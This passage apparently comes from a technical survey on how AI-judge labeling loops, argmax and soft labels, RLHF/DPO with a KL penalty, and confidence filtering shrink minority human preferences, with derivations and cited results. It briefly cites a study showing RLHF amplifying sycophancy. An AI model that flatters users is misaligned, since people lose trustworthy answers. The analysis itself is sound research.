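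Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved the corresponding result for word frequencies in a body of text that models keep rewriting. A rare word's expected frequency never changes, but random variation around it accumulates. A word with frequency *p* is missing from a batch of *M* words with probability (1 − p)^M. The same formula applies to labels, so a sample of five labels misses a 40% minority about 8% of the time and a 5% minority 77% of the time. Replacing only part of the data slows the drift. If each round replaces half of it, the variance added per round is a quarter of what full replacement would add.

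Sampling therefore keeps the minority's share of the whole dataset but not the spread on each item. In the running example, every comparison has a unanimous label once drift is complete. On average, 12 of the 20 disputed items end with A and 8 with B, and 4 of the 80 lopsided items also end with B. At 100 judgments per comparison, the 12 items that end with B across both groups hold 1,200 judgments for B, the same total as among the raters. A check of the overall proportions would therefore not detect that no disputed items are left. On individual items, the sampled labels end up even further from the raters' judgments than argmax labels do, with a mean total variation distance of 0.17, compared with 0.12 for a judge that always answers A.

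Real models generalize across items, so the effective *N* is the number of labels on all the items a model treats as similar. Common kinds of dispute, such as long answers against short ones, should drift very slowly, but unusual ones are at more risk. Slow drift also requires independent draws. *Break Step* (2026) studies recursive training in which every request uses the same random numbers. In its model, for small probabilities, a fresh shared draw in each generation adds about a thousand times as much variance as a pool of 2,100 independent samples. Replaying the same draw in every generation is worse, because the errors all push in the same direction. Developers who fix a judge's random seed to make labels reproducible could run into either problem.

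Adding a few fresh human labels each round counteracts drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, derived the level at which diversity settles when each generation learns from *n* samples of its parent's output and *m* samples of real data. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity remains, regardless of *n*. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%. For an item with five sampled labels and one new human label per round, the exact formula gives 62.5%, so D would settle at about 0.30 instead of zero. Rare answers require more human labels, and developers would need 20 on an item to have about a 63% chance of seeing a 5% minority answer in a given round.

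This favorable result depends on the other labels being unbiased samples. If a pipeline adds ten human labels to 1,000 argmax labels, the minority's share is 0.4 × 10/1,010, or 0.4%, instead of 40%. Under argmax, the minority's share depends on the proportion of human labels, so adding a small number of them barely raises it.

### Soft labels and imperfect fit

A soft label avoids the randomness because it stores 0.6 and 0.4 directly. Training on it normally minimizes cross-entropy, which for a model that gives A a probability *q* is

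L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

The derivative is zero where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. A model that fits its labels exactly therefore reproduces the split in every round, both on each item and over the whole dataset. Riis proved a general version for text, showing that cross-entropy training recovers the published distribution if the model can represent it, and otherwise finds the closest one it can represent.

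But since every split is a fixed point, nothing corrects an error either. If training leaves each model slightly more confident than its labels, by the equivalent of sampling at T = 0.9, soft labels follow the same path to 76% and 97% as before. A model that is slightly underconfident drifts toward 50–50. (Repeated self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own soft labels, has effects of its own that a later section describes.)

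Gilestro measured errors of both kinds in small networks retrained on their own output. Two sequence generators smoothed the distribution, giving some probability to items they had never seen, and lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator sharpened the distribution, and without real data it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. With about 10% real data, it kept all thirty. The direction of the error depended on the architecture, and the networks generated data rather than labels, so these experiments don't show whether a language-model judge would smooth or sharpen the distribution.

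### Taori and Hashimoto's data feedback loops

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) uses theory and experiments to study a loop in which models label part of their successors' training data. In its example, some users of an image tagger tag their photos by hand and others accept the model's tags, and the developer later trains the next version on all the photos. Each round adds *m* human-labeled examples and *k* model-labeled ones to the dataset, and the developer keeps all the older data.

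They illustrate the danger with pictures of women who work in healthcare. The pictures don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, and the dataset has twice as many nurses as doctors. The most accurate classifier uses argmax and labels every woman a nurse. It is right 67% of the time, but it makes the next dataset more lopsided. A classifier that samples its labels, calling a random two thirds of the women nurses, keeps the original ratio but is right only 5/9 of the time (56%). Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore favor the argmax classifier, which labels no one a doctor.

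Taori and Hashimoto track a bias statistic, such as the share of women tagged as nurses. They call a training procedure consistently calibrated, with error δ, if the average bias of its models' labels is within δ of the bias in their training data, for any labeling of the same kind of inputs. Their main theorem states that the bias then never moves further from the original human data than

δ(m + k)/m.

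The bound follows from a steady-state argument. Let *b* be the extra bias in the training data. The model's labels can add δ to it, for a total of b + δ, but they make up only k/(m + k) of the new data, and the human labels have no extra bias. So b stops changing when b = (b + δ)k/(m + k), which gives b = δk/m. Adding the model's own δ gives the bound. The bias can reach 2δ if half of the new labels are human, and 5δ if a fifth are.

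The theorem assumes that δ does not grow with the dataset and that people keep adding labels. The bound goes to infinity as *m* approaches zero, so it gives no guarantee for a relabeling loop without new human labels. When *m* is zero, the fuller version of the formula still limits the growth to roughly the logarithm of the dataset's size, but only because the original human labels stay in the data. A pipeline that discards those labels loses this limit too.

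A model that samples from a well-learned distribution automatically has a small δ. An argmax model is not guaranteed a small δ, though some classifiers come close to that guarantee. Earlier research found that networks trained until they fit every training label, including the noisy ones, tend to reproduce the mix of labels in the training data across a group of ambiguous inputs, even though each prediction is an argmax. Such a network would label about a third of the ambiguous women as doctors, but give any one picture the same label every time.

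Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory in three settings.

The image experiment used a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 (a set of small pictures in ten categories) in which half of the images were dogs. The dataset started at 50,000 images and grew by 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The share of images that the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models labeled 80% of the new data, and by 0.3 points when they labeled half. Accuracy rose by 1.6 and 2.4 points, respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. Subsampling the training set to keep it at its original size, which is closer to a pipeline that relabels a fixed pool of items, increased the bias more. The loop had little to amplify because few of these pictures are ambiguous.

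The role-labeling experiment had much more ambiguity. The model had to name the activity in a photo and the people and objects involved. For activities in which the dataset labeled 60% to 80% of the people as female, the average was 70%, but the first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%, so even an equal number of human labels barely slowed the drift. For male-majority activities, which were 20% to 40% female in the data, predictions fell to below 10% female. The model was moving each activity toward its existing majority label rather than developing a general preference for one gender.

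In the text experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences using either nucleus sampling or beam search. Nucleus sampling draws from the most probable tokens, while beam search looks for the single most probable continuation and so resembles argmax. After 13 rounds with 80% model-written data, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a rough sign of repetitive text, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search increase exceeded the theoretical bound, which assumes a calibration condition that beam search does not guarantee. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to about 11.5% with beam search, compared with 23% of the original human continuations. The fall may be welcome, but it was a side effect of beam search's tendency to drop uncommon traits.

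Training the beam-search model five times as long, until it nearly memorized its data, cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. It also raised the model's perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly it predicts, from 32 to 599. The result is therefore more useful as confirmation of the theory than as a remedy.

These results are from 2022, and the largest language model they used was GPT-2 Large. In 2026, Riis reached the same distinction by a different route. A population that publishes samples passes on the distribution it learned, while one that publishes its most probable choices passes on a deterministic rule, which can change abruptly near a tie. Riis proved this for simple models that predict each word from the few before it, so direct evidence from large judges is still limited to single rounds.

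### The mean and the mode of a judge's scores

One of these single-round studies shows that argmax labels also discard information that helps predict which response people prefer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) took verdicts from GPT-4o and three smaller judges and compared the mode, which is the judge's most probable answer, with the mean, which is the average of all possible answers weighted by probability. On two collections of human preferences, RewardBench and MT-Bench, the mean predicted the preferred response more accurately than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

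Most of the difference came from ties. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation, the mode gave both responses in a RewardBench pair the same score 17% of the time. The means still differed slightly, and they ranked those pairs correctly 72% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mode tied on 35% of the pairs, and the means ranked 69% of those correctly.

For a choice between two responses, the mean is the probability of A, so storing it is the same as storing a soft label. On a scale from 1 to 9, the mean holds less information than the full distribution. For example, a judge that is certain of a 5 and a judge split evenly between 1 and 9 both have a mean of 5.

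The accuracy results also provide little evidence about disputed items, because on MT-Bench Wang and colleagues computed accuracy only for the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which the human judges were unanimous. For all 1,814, they measured squared error against the average human vote, and the mean again did better than the mode, with an error of 0.097 compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o's scores. However, an AI judge's uncertainty correlated only weakly with human disagreement. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27. On MT-Bench preferences, the judge's whole distribution matched the spread of human votes little better than a single fixed answer did, although using the whole distribution did help with HelpSteer2 scores.

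Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict narrows its distribution. In GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench, the average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.114 without chain-of-thought and 0.012 with it. (A 60–40 split between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.49.) The spread shrank in every setting that Wang and colleagues tested with GPT-4o and Llama. They attribute this to the judge committing to one line of argument, as the simulated shoppers seemed to do. Chain-of-thought also often lowered accuracy. When judges scored responses and the researchers took the mean, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. However, smaller judges relied heavily on chain-of-thought when choosing directly between two responses. A pipeline that stores soft labels from a judge that reasons first may therefore be storing labels that are almost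 the same as argmax labels.

More recent work also supports keeping the distribution. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's average score correlated better with human ratings than its most probable score in most tests. Its system combines the full distributions of six small judges before computing a score. Of the three temperatures tested for the combined distribution, 0.7 worked best on validation data, and a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. If all six judges put 60% on A, the combined distribution puts 64% on it, and two more rounds would raise that to 70% and then 77%. The system scores each response only once, so the sharpening does no cumulative harm there. In a loop, however, a setting chosen for its fit to average ratings could shrink the minority's share each round.

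### How two early AI-feedback pipelines stored labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used soft labels in one of the first large AI-feedback pipelines, at Anthropic. Human raters judged helpfulness, and a language model judged which of two responses was less harmful, following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The developers stored the model's token probabilities for options (A) and (B) as soft labels and trained a reward model on them. This worked much better than storing 0 or 1. They suspected this was because the model was well calibrated. On a set of test questions, its probabilities matched how often its answers were right, though not necessarily how people's judgments split.

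When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason step by step, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, as Wang and colleagues later found with newer judges. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more, so they used that range for their main results. Without clamping, the trained chatbot gave more extreme responses, probably because more extreme labels train the reward model to score the two responses further apart. A reward model that fits a 60–40 label exactly gives them scores that differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, while one that fits a 99–1 label gives scores that differ by 4.6.

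The 40% minority share in clamped labels comes from the developers' setting, not from the judge. Since nearly every probability was close to 0 or 1 before clamping, nearly all labels became 60–40 or 40–60, whether or not people would have agreed on the item. In the running example, a clamped judge that favors A would match the raters perfectly on the 20 disputed comparisons and miss by 0.35 on each of the other 80, for a mean distance of 0.28. Plain argmax labels would be closer overall, at 0.12. Over repeated rounds, clamping does stop the labels from moving toward certainty, because 60% is now a fixed point that even a fully confident judge returns to. But it does so by giving every item the same label strength, so later models can't learn which items people dispute.

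Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also stored soft labels. They asked their judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, which of two responses was better and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". Because a judge can favor whichever response comes first, they asked it in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging corrects the bias but can create a false appearance of disagreement. If the judge gives 95% to the first response in either order, the item ends up with a 50–50 label, the same as an item that divides people evenly.

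Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on the soft labels. To check the judge's quality, however, they converted each label to its argmax, so [0.6, 0.4] became [1, 0], and counted how often it matched a single human preference. For summaries, this check used only comparisons where the human rater was highly confident.

They also tried averaging the judge's probabilities over 16 separately sampled explanations, which can recover some of the spread that a single explanation removes. Agreement with the human preference fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a sampling temperature of 0.3 and to 72.8% at 1.0, and they kept the single explanation. The agreement score compares argmax labels with one human vote per item, so it cannot measure whether the averaged labels fit the range of human opinion better or worse than the originals.

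## How preference training turns a majority into near-unanimity

Soft labels can preserve a 60–40 split in the training data. How that split affects the next model depends on two training steps, fitting the reward model and then training the chatbot against it. DPO combines these steps but in theory has the same optimum. Reward models tend to fail to identify which pairs people disagree about, and training the chatbot can turn a modest majority into near-certainty even when the reward model is exactly right.

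### Reward models and disputed pairs

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and ranks items by comparing them in pairs. It gives each response a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 0 between the scores for A and B corresponds to a 50% chance that A is preferred, a gap of 0.405 to 60%, and a gap of 2.9 to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If the data include every vote on a pair that split 60–40 for A, and the model can fit them, the gap settles at 0.405, as it would with a soft label. If only the majority's answer is recorded, A wins every comparison, and a wider gap always makes the data more probable, so the gap has no finite value at which to settle.

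The gap is a single number, and it can be near zero either because two responses are equally good or because they divide people evenly. Similarly, a 60% preference for A can mean that six in ten raters always prefer A or that every rater leans slightly toward it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference training, cites a result that pairwise votes alone cannot reveal how many raters hold each preference. Finding that out requires rankings of three or more responses.

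Zhang and colleagues studied how reward models handle disputed pairs. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with each annotator's vote as a separate example. They then tested the models on about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average probability that the Bradley–Terry models assigned to whichever response they scored higher.

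| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Annotators diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

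The models did give closer scores to ties, where two responses were about equally good. But they scored disputed pairs much like agreed ones. Training on all the votes made the models less confident about every pair, when it should have made them less confident mainly about the disputed ones. Using narrow score gaps to identify pairs with significant disagreement gave an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance (1 is perfect). Reward models that predict a spread as well as a score did better, and a later section covers them.

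Zhang and colleagues conclude that when annotators disagree, standard reward models learn to strongly favor one response instead of predicting a middle-ground score. This happens even when the training data include the dissenting votes. A likely reason is that annotators often split over pairs whose responses differ sharply in something like length. Annotators favor longer answers overall, although individuals disagree, so a model that learns this tendency will score a very long response far above a very short one.

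MultiPref had only 178 diverging test pairs and HelpSteer2 had only 147. With three to five votes each, some of these pairs probably have a lopsided split in the wider population, which would blur the contrast with agreed pairs. This doesn't explain why the MultiPref models were most confident where annotators on both sides felt strongly.

An AI judge behaved similarly on the same data. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of the diverging pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often in diverging pairs (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%). It also consistently favored certain kinds of response. When annotators disagreed over a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous prompts, it gave responses that covered several interpretations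 an average score of 8.48 out of 10, and responses that asked for clarification 6.94. A reward model trained on such labels can learn the judge's preferences in these disputes as general rules.

### The optimum for two responses

Now suppose the reward model is perfect and gives a 60–40 pair a gap of exactly 0.405. Developers use it to train the chatbot, which in this role they call the policy, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard objective is

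expected reward − β · D(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, usually the chatbot before preference training. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from earlier, and β sets the strength of the penalty on the policy for moving away from the reference.

With only two possible responses, the optimum takes a few lines. Let *x* be the policy's probability of writing A and *a* the reference model's. The objective becomes

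J(x) = x r_A + (1 − x) r_B − β [x ln(x/a) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − a))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(a/(1 − a)) + (r_A − r_B)/β

Training therefore starts from the reference model's log-odds and adds the reward gap divided by β. If a share *p* of raters prefers A, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), so the odds are

x/(1 − x) = a/(1 − a) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that both RLHF and DPO lead to a policy π ∝ π_ref · p^(1/β). If the reference policy favors neither answer and β = 0.1, the 60–40 preference for A becomes odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the policy writes A 98.3% of the time.

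The next table gives the policy's share of A for other values, again with an even reference.

| Human split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 95 to 5 | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. Preference training changes the odds in the same way as sampling labels at a temperature equal to β, so its effect is far more severe than that of the 0.5 temperature in the earlier example. If the 100 comparisons in the running example went through preference training at β = 0.1, the equivalent of about 34 of the 1,200 dissenting judgments would remain, compared with 97 after three rounds of five-vote labels.

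The same thing happens with more than two options. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, people split 55, 20, 15 and 10% among four answers to a question about income inequality. At β = 0.1, the formula gives the top answer 99.996%. The effect also extends beyond opinions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that any trait more common among high-scoring responses becomes even more common as optimization gets stronger.

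### When the trained model becomes the next reference

In the β = 1 column, the policy reproduces the human split only while the reference is even. After one round the policy is at 60–40, and if developers use it as the next reference, the next round starts from that split. The table follows the 60–40 pair at β = 1.

| Setup | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference stays even | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
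| Trained model becomes the reference; labels keep the human split | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Trained model becomes the reference and supplies the labels | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

In the second row, each round adds the same reward gap to the log-odds, so *n* rounds at β have the same result as one round at β/n. In the third row, the labels grow more lopsided along with the reference, and each round after the first multiplies the log-odds by 1 + 1/β. That factor is above 1 for every β, so a stronger penalty slows the drift but doesn't stop it. At β = 0.1, the factor is 11, though little of the minority share remains after the first round.

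Real pipelines vary in how closely they resemble the lower rows. Iterative DPO, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, alternates between generating preference data with the current model and training on that data. A developer who starts each generation from a newly pretrained model resets the reference at least partly, though the fine-tuning examples may still come from the previous model.

The third row also assumes that a model is as likely to write A as to choose A when judging. If preference training rewards verdicts, the formula applies directly, because a verdict is itself a response. Otherwise, the loss affects the next labels only to the extent that a habit of writing one kind of answer carries over to judging, which the derivation can't establish.

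A developer who kept the reference model and knew β could still recover the original split from the trained policy, though not by asking it for a verdict. At the DPO optimum, β times the log of π/π_ref equals the reward, up to a constant that is the same for both responses. For the 60–40 pair, the policy writes A 98.3% of the time, which is odds of about 58 to 1, and 0.1 × ln 58 is about 0.405, the log-odds of a 60–40 split.

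### Preference collapse and preference matching

The reference model alone can remove a minority's answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which training virtually disregards minority preferences, and showed that it can occur even with a perfect reward model. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the optimal policy, however many raters prefer that response.

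In less extreme cases, the reference can reverse the majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A but the reference writes A only 10% of the time. At β = 1, the policy's odds of writing A are 1.5 × 1/9, so it writes A 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, it writes A 87% of the time. Lowering β thus moves the policy from preserving the reference's skew to exaggerating the majority. Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence still leaves the policy dependent on the reference.

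Xiao and colleagues measured how skewed reference models are by drawing two random responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing their probabilities. In most pairs, the reference model assigned nearly all the probability to one response, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. The researchers suspect that response length causes the skew, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks with each added token. The skew is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it may seem, because a model can express the same view in many wordings, and a long wording can be improbable even when the view is common.

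Their remedy is a different penalty. They define a preference-matching policy as one whose probabilities equal those implied by the rewards:

π(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′)

For the 60–40 pair, this is 60–40. They then look for a penalty term R(π) that makes such a policy the optimum of expected reward plus R. The optimum conditions lead to a differential equation,

π R″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0,

and its solutions are −ln π plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −ln π is the entropy of the policy, so the new objective is simply reward plus entropy, with no reference model and a weight of exactly 1. Xiao and colleagues want the match only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

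Without a reference model, however, the smaller model, OPT-1.3B, stopped producing coherent text. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Nearly all token strings are nonsense that the reward model never learned to score, and the entropy term favors spreading probability over them. The researchers therefore applied the entropy term only where the reference model's probability was above a threshold, and kept a KL-style penalty elsewhere.

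They tested this conditional version on a public dataset of 112,000 human comparisons, measuring the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 with Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 with OPT-1.3B. These are the headline results, and the Llama one used β = 1. At β = 0.1, which is closer to common practice, the best Llama figure was 1.33 compared with 1.53, a 13% improvement.

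The new models matched the reward model better, but their outputs had lower entropy than those of standard RLHF in nearly every setting and were about twice as long. A better match would not necessarily bring the policy closer to people's preferences, since the target was the reward model's preferences and not the annotators' votes. If reward models score disputed pairs like agreed ones, as Zhang and colleagues found, a policy that matches them perfectly copies that mistake.

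### Soft preference learning

Slocum and colleagues also change the entropy term, but they keep the reference model. The KL penalty combines two quantities: the policy's entropy, and its cross-entropy with the reference, which is low when the policy writes what the reference would find probable. Standard training weights both by β. Soft preference learning gives entropy its own weight, α:

expected reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

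The optimum becomes π ∝ π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α). Setting α = β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO, while α = 1 and β = 0 gives preference matching. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the 60–40 pair stays at 60–40 if the reference model produces both answers equally often. If the reference produces A only 10% of the time, the policy produces it 55% of the time, so the method also reduces the distortion caused by an uneven reference.

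The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. Raising the ordinary temperature flattens the distribution for each token separately, and the errors compound over a long answer until it turns into gibberish. Flattening the distribution over whole responses preserves their ranking, so a coherent answer remains more probable than an incoherent one.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B models with DPO and with their own method, both at β = 0.1, and generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They compared three measures of quality with three of diversity. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine combinations, and beat every sampling method they tried in six. On 60 political statements, with 32 responses to each, a whole-response temperature of 2 produced a wider range of stances than ordinary DPO and stayed more coherent than DPO at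 a token temperature of 1.4. The researchers did not compare these stances with those of a human population, so the experiment shows more variety but not proportional representation.

Greater variety helped the model solve hard problems when it had many attempts. At a whole-response temperature of 1.1, it found a correct answer to the hardest grade-school mathematics problems within 128 attempts 58% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary DPO. But variety also lowered its single-attempt accuracy on the easy problems from 34% to 24%.

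That cost came from a setting that does very little for minorities. At β = 0.1, a temperature of 1.1 leaves response B in the 60–40 pair with 2.4% in theory, compared with 1.7% under DPO. A temperature of 2 leaves it with 12%, and restoring the full 40% takes a temperature of 10. Slocum and colleagues tried temperatures up to 11 but found that a middle ground worked best. They suggest that part of the disagreement in the training data is random error, which a stronger majority removes. (A later section examines when that is true.)

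### How far practice follows the formula

Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both blame the KL penalty for the concentration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the objective of maximizing expected reward, which the penalty only opposes. The second account fits the algebra better, because without the penalty the policy would always write A, even for a 51–49 pair. The penalty's faults are that it is usually too weak and that it ties the policy to the reference. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion about the mode-seeking explanation described earlier. With weak regularization, the target itself tends to be concentrated in either direction of the divergence, so reversing the direction is not a reliable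 fix.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimum gives some probability to every response that has some under the reference. That is consistent with near-unanimity, because the 1.7% left to response B is still some probability. But a remainder that small is easy to lose in the next round, since a sample of five labels would miss response B 92% of the time.

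These results describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates the concentration of a trained model's responses into a part caused by the objective and a part caused by limited data, model capacity or incomplete optimization. More data can shrink only the second part. The paper does not establish that the optimum is more concentrated than human responses. That depends on the reward, the reference model and the distribution of human responses.

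Stopping training early preserves more of the minority's share. Under idealized training on reward alone, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that the log of the ratio between two responses' probabilities (their log-odds) changes linearly. For the 60–40 pair at β = 0.1, a policy whose log-odds have moved halfway to the optimum writes A 88% of the time, and one that has moved a tenth of the way writes it 60%. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to have used early stopping, but object that it only delays reaching a biased target. In a repeated labeling loop, the next round can resume where the last one stopped.

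Incomplete training can also make things worse. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training, so it overfits more easily than RLHF with an explicit penalty. If the stored labels are argmax labels, *p* is 1 and the optimum has no minority at any β, so only early stopping or some other limit preserves one. IPO, a variant of DPO, sets such a limit by training toward a fixed margin, but in their survey's version of the formula, with β = 0.1 and an even reference, that margin still gives the majority answer a probability of 99.995%.

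The obvious alternative is a larger β, though its effect depends on the scale of the rewards: doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Xiao and colleagues use this to defend small values, arguing that a learned reward model is imperfect and that dividing its scores by β may bring them closer to people's true preferences. Figures from Zhang and colleagues partly support this. After training on all the MultiPref votes, the reward model gave the majority's choice only a 67% probability of being preferred on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority. If the reference model favors neither response, β = 0.1 turns that 67% into 99.9%, which is about right for such pairs. At β = 1 it would stay at 67%, and a third of the time the policy would write the response that nobody favored.

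But the same reward model gave disputed pairs an average of 66%, and β = 0.1 turns that into 99.9% too. One β applies to every pair, so a developer who raises it to protect the disputed answers also makes the answers that everyone rejected more likely.

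## How filtering and selection remove disputed items and minority answers

The calculations so far assume that every comparison stays in the dataset. In practice, developers filter labeled items before training, and they often drop those the judge labeled inconsistently or with low confidence. Many pipelines also use the judge to select which of a model's own answers become training data. Later models learn to write the kinds of answer the judge selected, and the other kinds gradually disappear from the pool of answers available to label.

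### A confidence threshold in the running example

Suppose people split 95–5 on 80 comparisons and 60–40 on another 20, and the judge's probabilities match those splits exactly. If developers keep only the comparisons where the judge assigns its preferred answer a probability of at least 0.8, they keep all 80 of the 95–5 comparisons and discard all 20 of the 60–40 ones.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
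|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 80 |
| Disputed comparisons | 20 | 0 |
| Dissenting human judgments on them | 1,200 | 400 |
| Mean human entropy (bits) | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Agreement with a random rater | 88% | 95% |

The last row gives the chance that the judge's argmax label matches a randomly chosen rater's vote. It rises from 88% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%) to 95%, although the filter changed no labels. Anyone who checks the labels against human votes will conclude that filtering improved them. If developers then store only the argmax labels, they also lose the remaining 400 dissenting judgments.

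An argmax label on a disputed comparison trains the next model to prefer A. If a filter removes the comparison instead, the model's verdict on it depends on what the model learned from the lopsided comparisons. If raters mostly favored the longer response in those, the model may favor the longer response on disputed items as well. Once its probability for A passes 0.8, the comparison returns to the dataset with a confident label.

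He, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran almost exactly this loop in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. They trained a reward model on a small set of labeled pairs, then used it to label a much larger unlabeled set, giving each pair the label the model rated most probable. They kept the labels with a confidence of at least 0.8, retrained on those plus the original labels, and repeated the process for three rounds. They filtered because, in their view, a model that trains on all of its own labels ends up where it started.

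With Gemma 2B as the reward model, about 135,000 of its labels passed the confidence threshold in the first round and 231,000 in the second, out of more than 500,000 unlabeled pairs. Many pairs that fell below the threshold in the first round therefore passed in the second, but more than half of the pool was excluded in each round. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a fixed correct choice, rose from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% when trained on all the original labels.

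Some of the added confidence was justified, because the first model had been underconfident and after three rounds its probabilities matched the recorded labels more closely. But calibration is averaged over pairs with similar confidence, so a group of pairs that all get 0.8 can be perfectly calibrated even if some have 95–5 splits and others 60–40.

The gains were also uneven. In the Chat Hard category, Gemma stayed at about 36%, and a smaller reward model, PairRM, fell from 53% to 43%. He et al. explain that the ordinary Chat category favors longer answers and Chat Hard favors simpler ones, so a small model improves on one at the expense of the other. The larger Llama 3 8B improved on both. RewardBench does not measure minority tastes, but length was also the most common source of disagreement among the human raters described earlier.

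The running example is idealized because the judge's confidence tracks human disagreement perfectly, so the filter deletes the disputed comparisons. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on majority labels were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, so a confidence threshold would remove similar shares of both. If such a filter kept 80 of the 100 comparisons, about 16 of the 20 disputed ones would remain, and argmax storage would record each as a plain win for A, as if it had never been disputed.

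### What existing pipelines discard

In *Skywork-VL Reward*, a paper on a reward model for images and text, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report discarding pairs with ambiguous or low-confidence judgments, and they counted "equal quality" as ambiguous. After they also removed duplicates, about 200,000 pairs remained. They then trained a provisional reward model to score the data. Where it gave two responses nearly the same score, GPT-4o wrote a new version of the chosen response. This turns a close comparison into a lopsided one, much as Olmo 3's developers did by adding responses from weak models.

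They excluded near-ties because the training loss depends only on which response ranks higher, so a near-tie gives an ambiguous signal. This makes sense for two equally good responses, but the filter also removes pairs on which people are evenly split.

Low-confidence items can be relabeled instead of deleted. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million. In the large automated stage, they accepted the pairs on which their reward model was confident and had language models relabel the uncertain ones.

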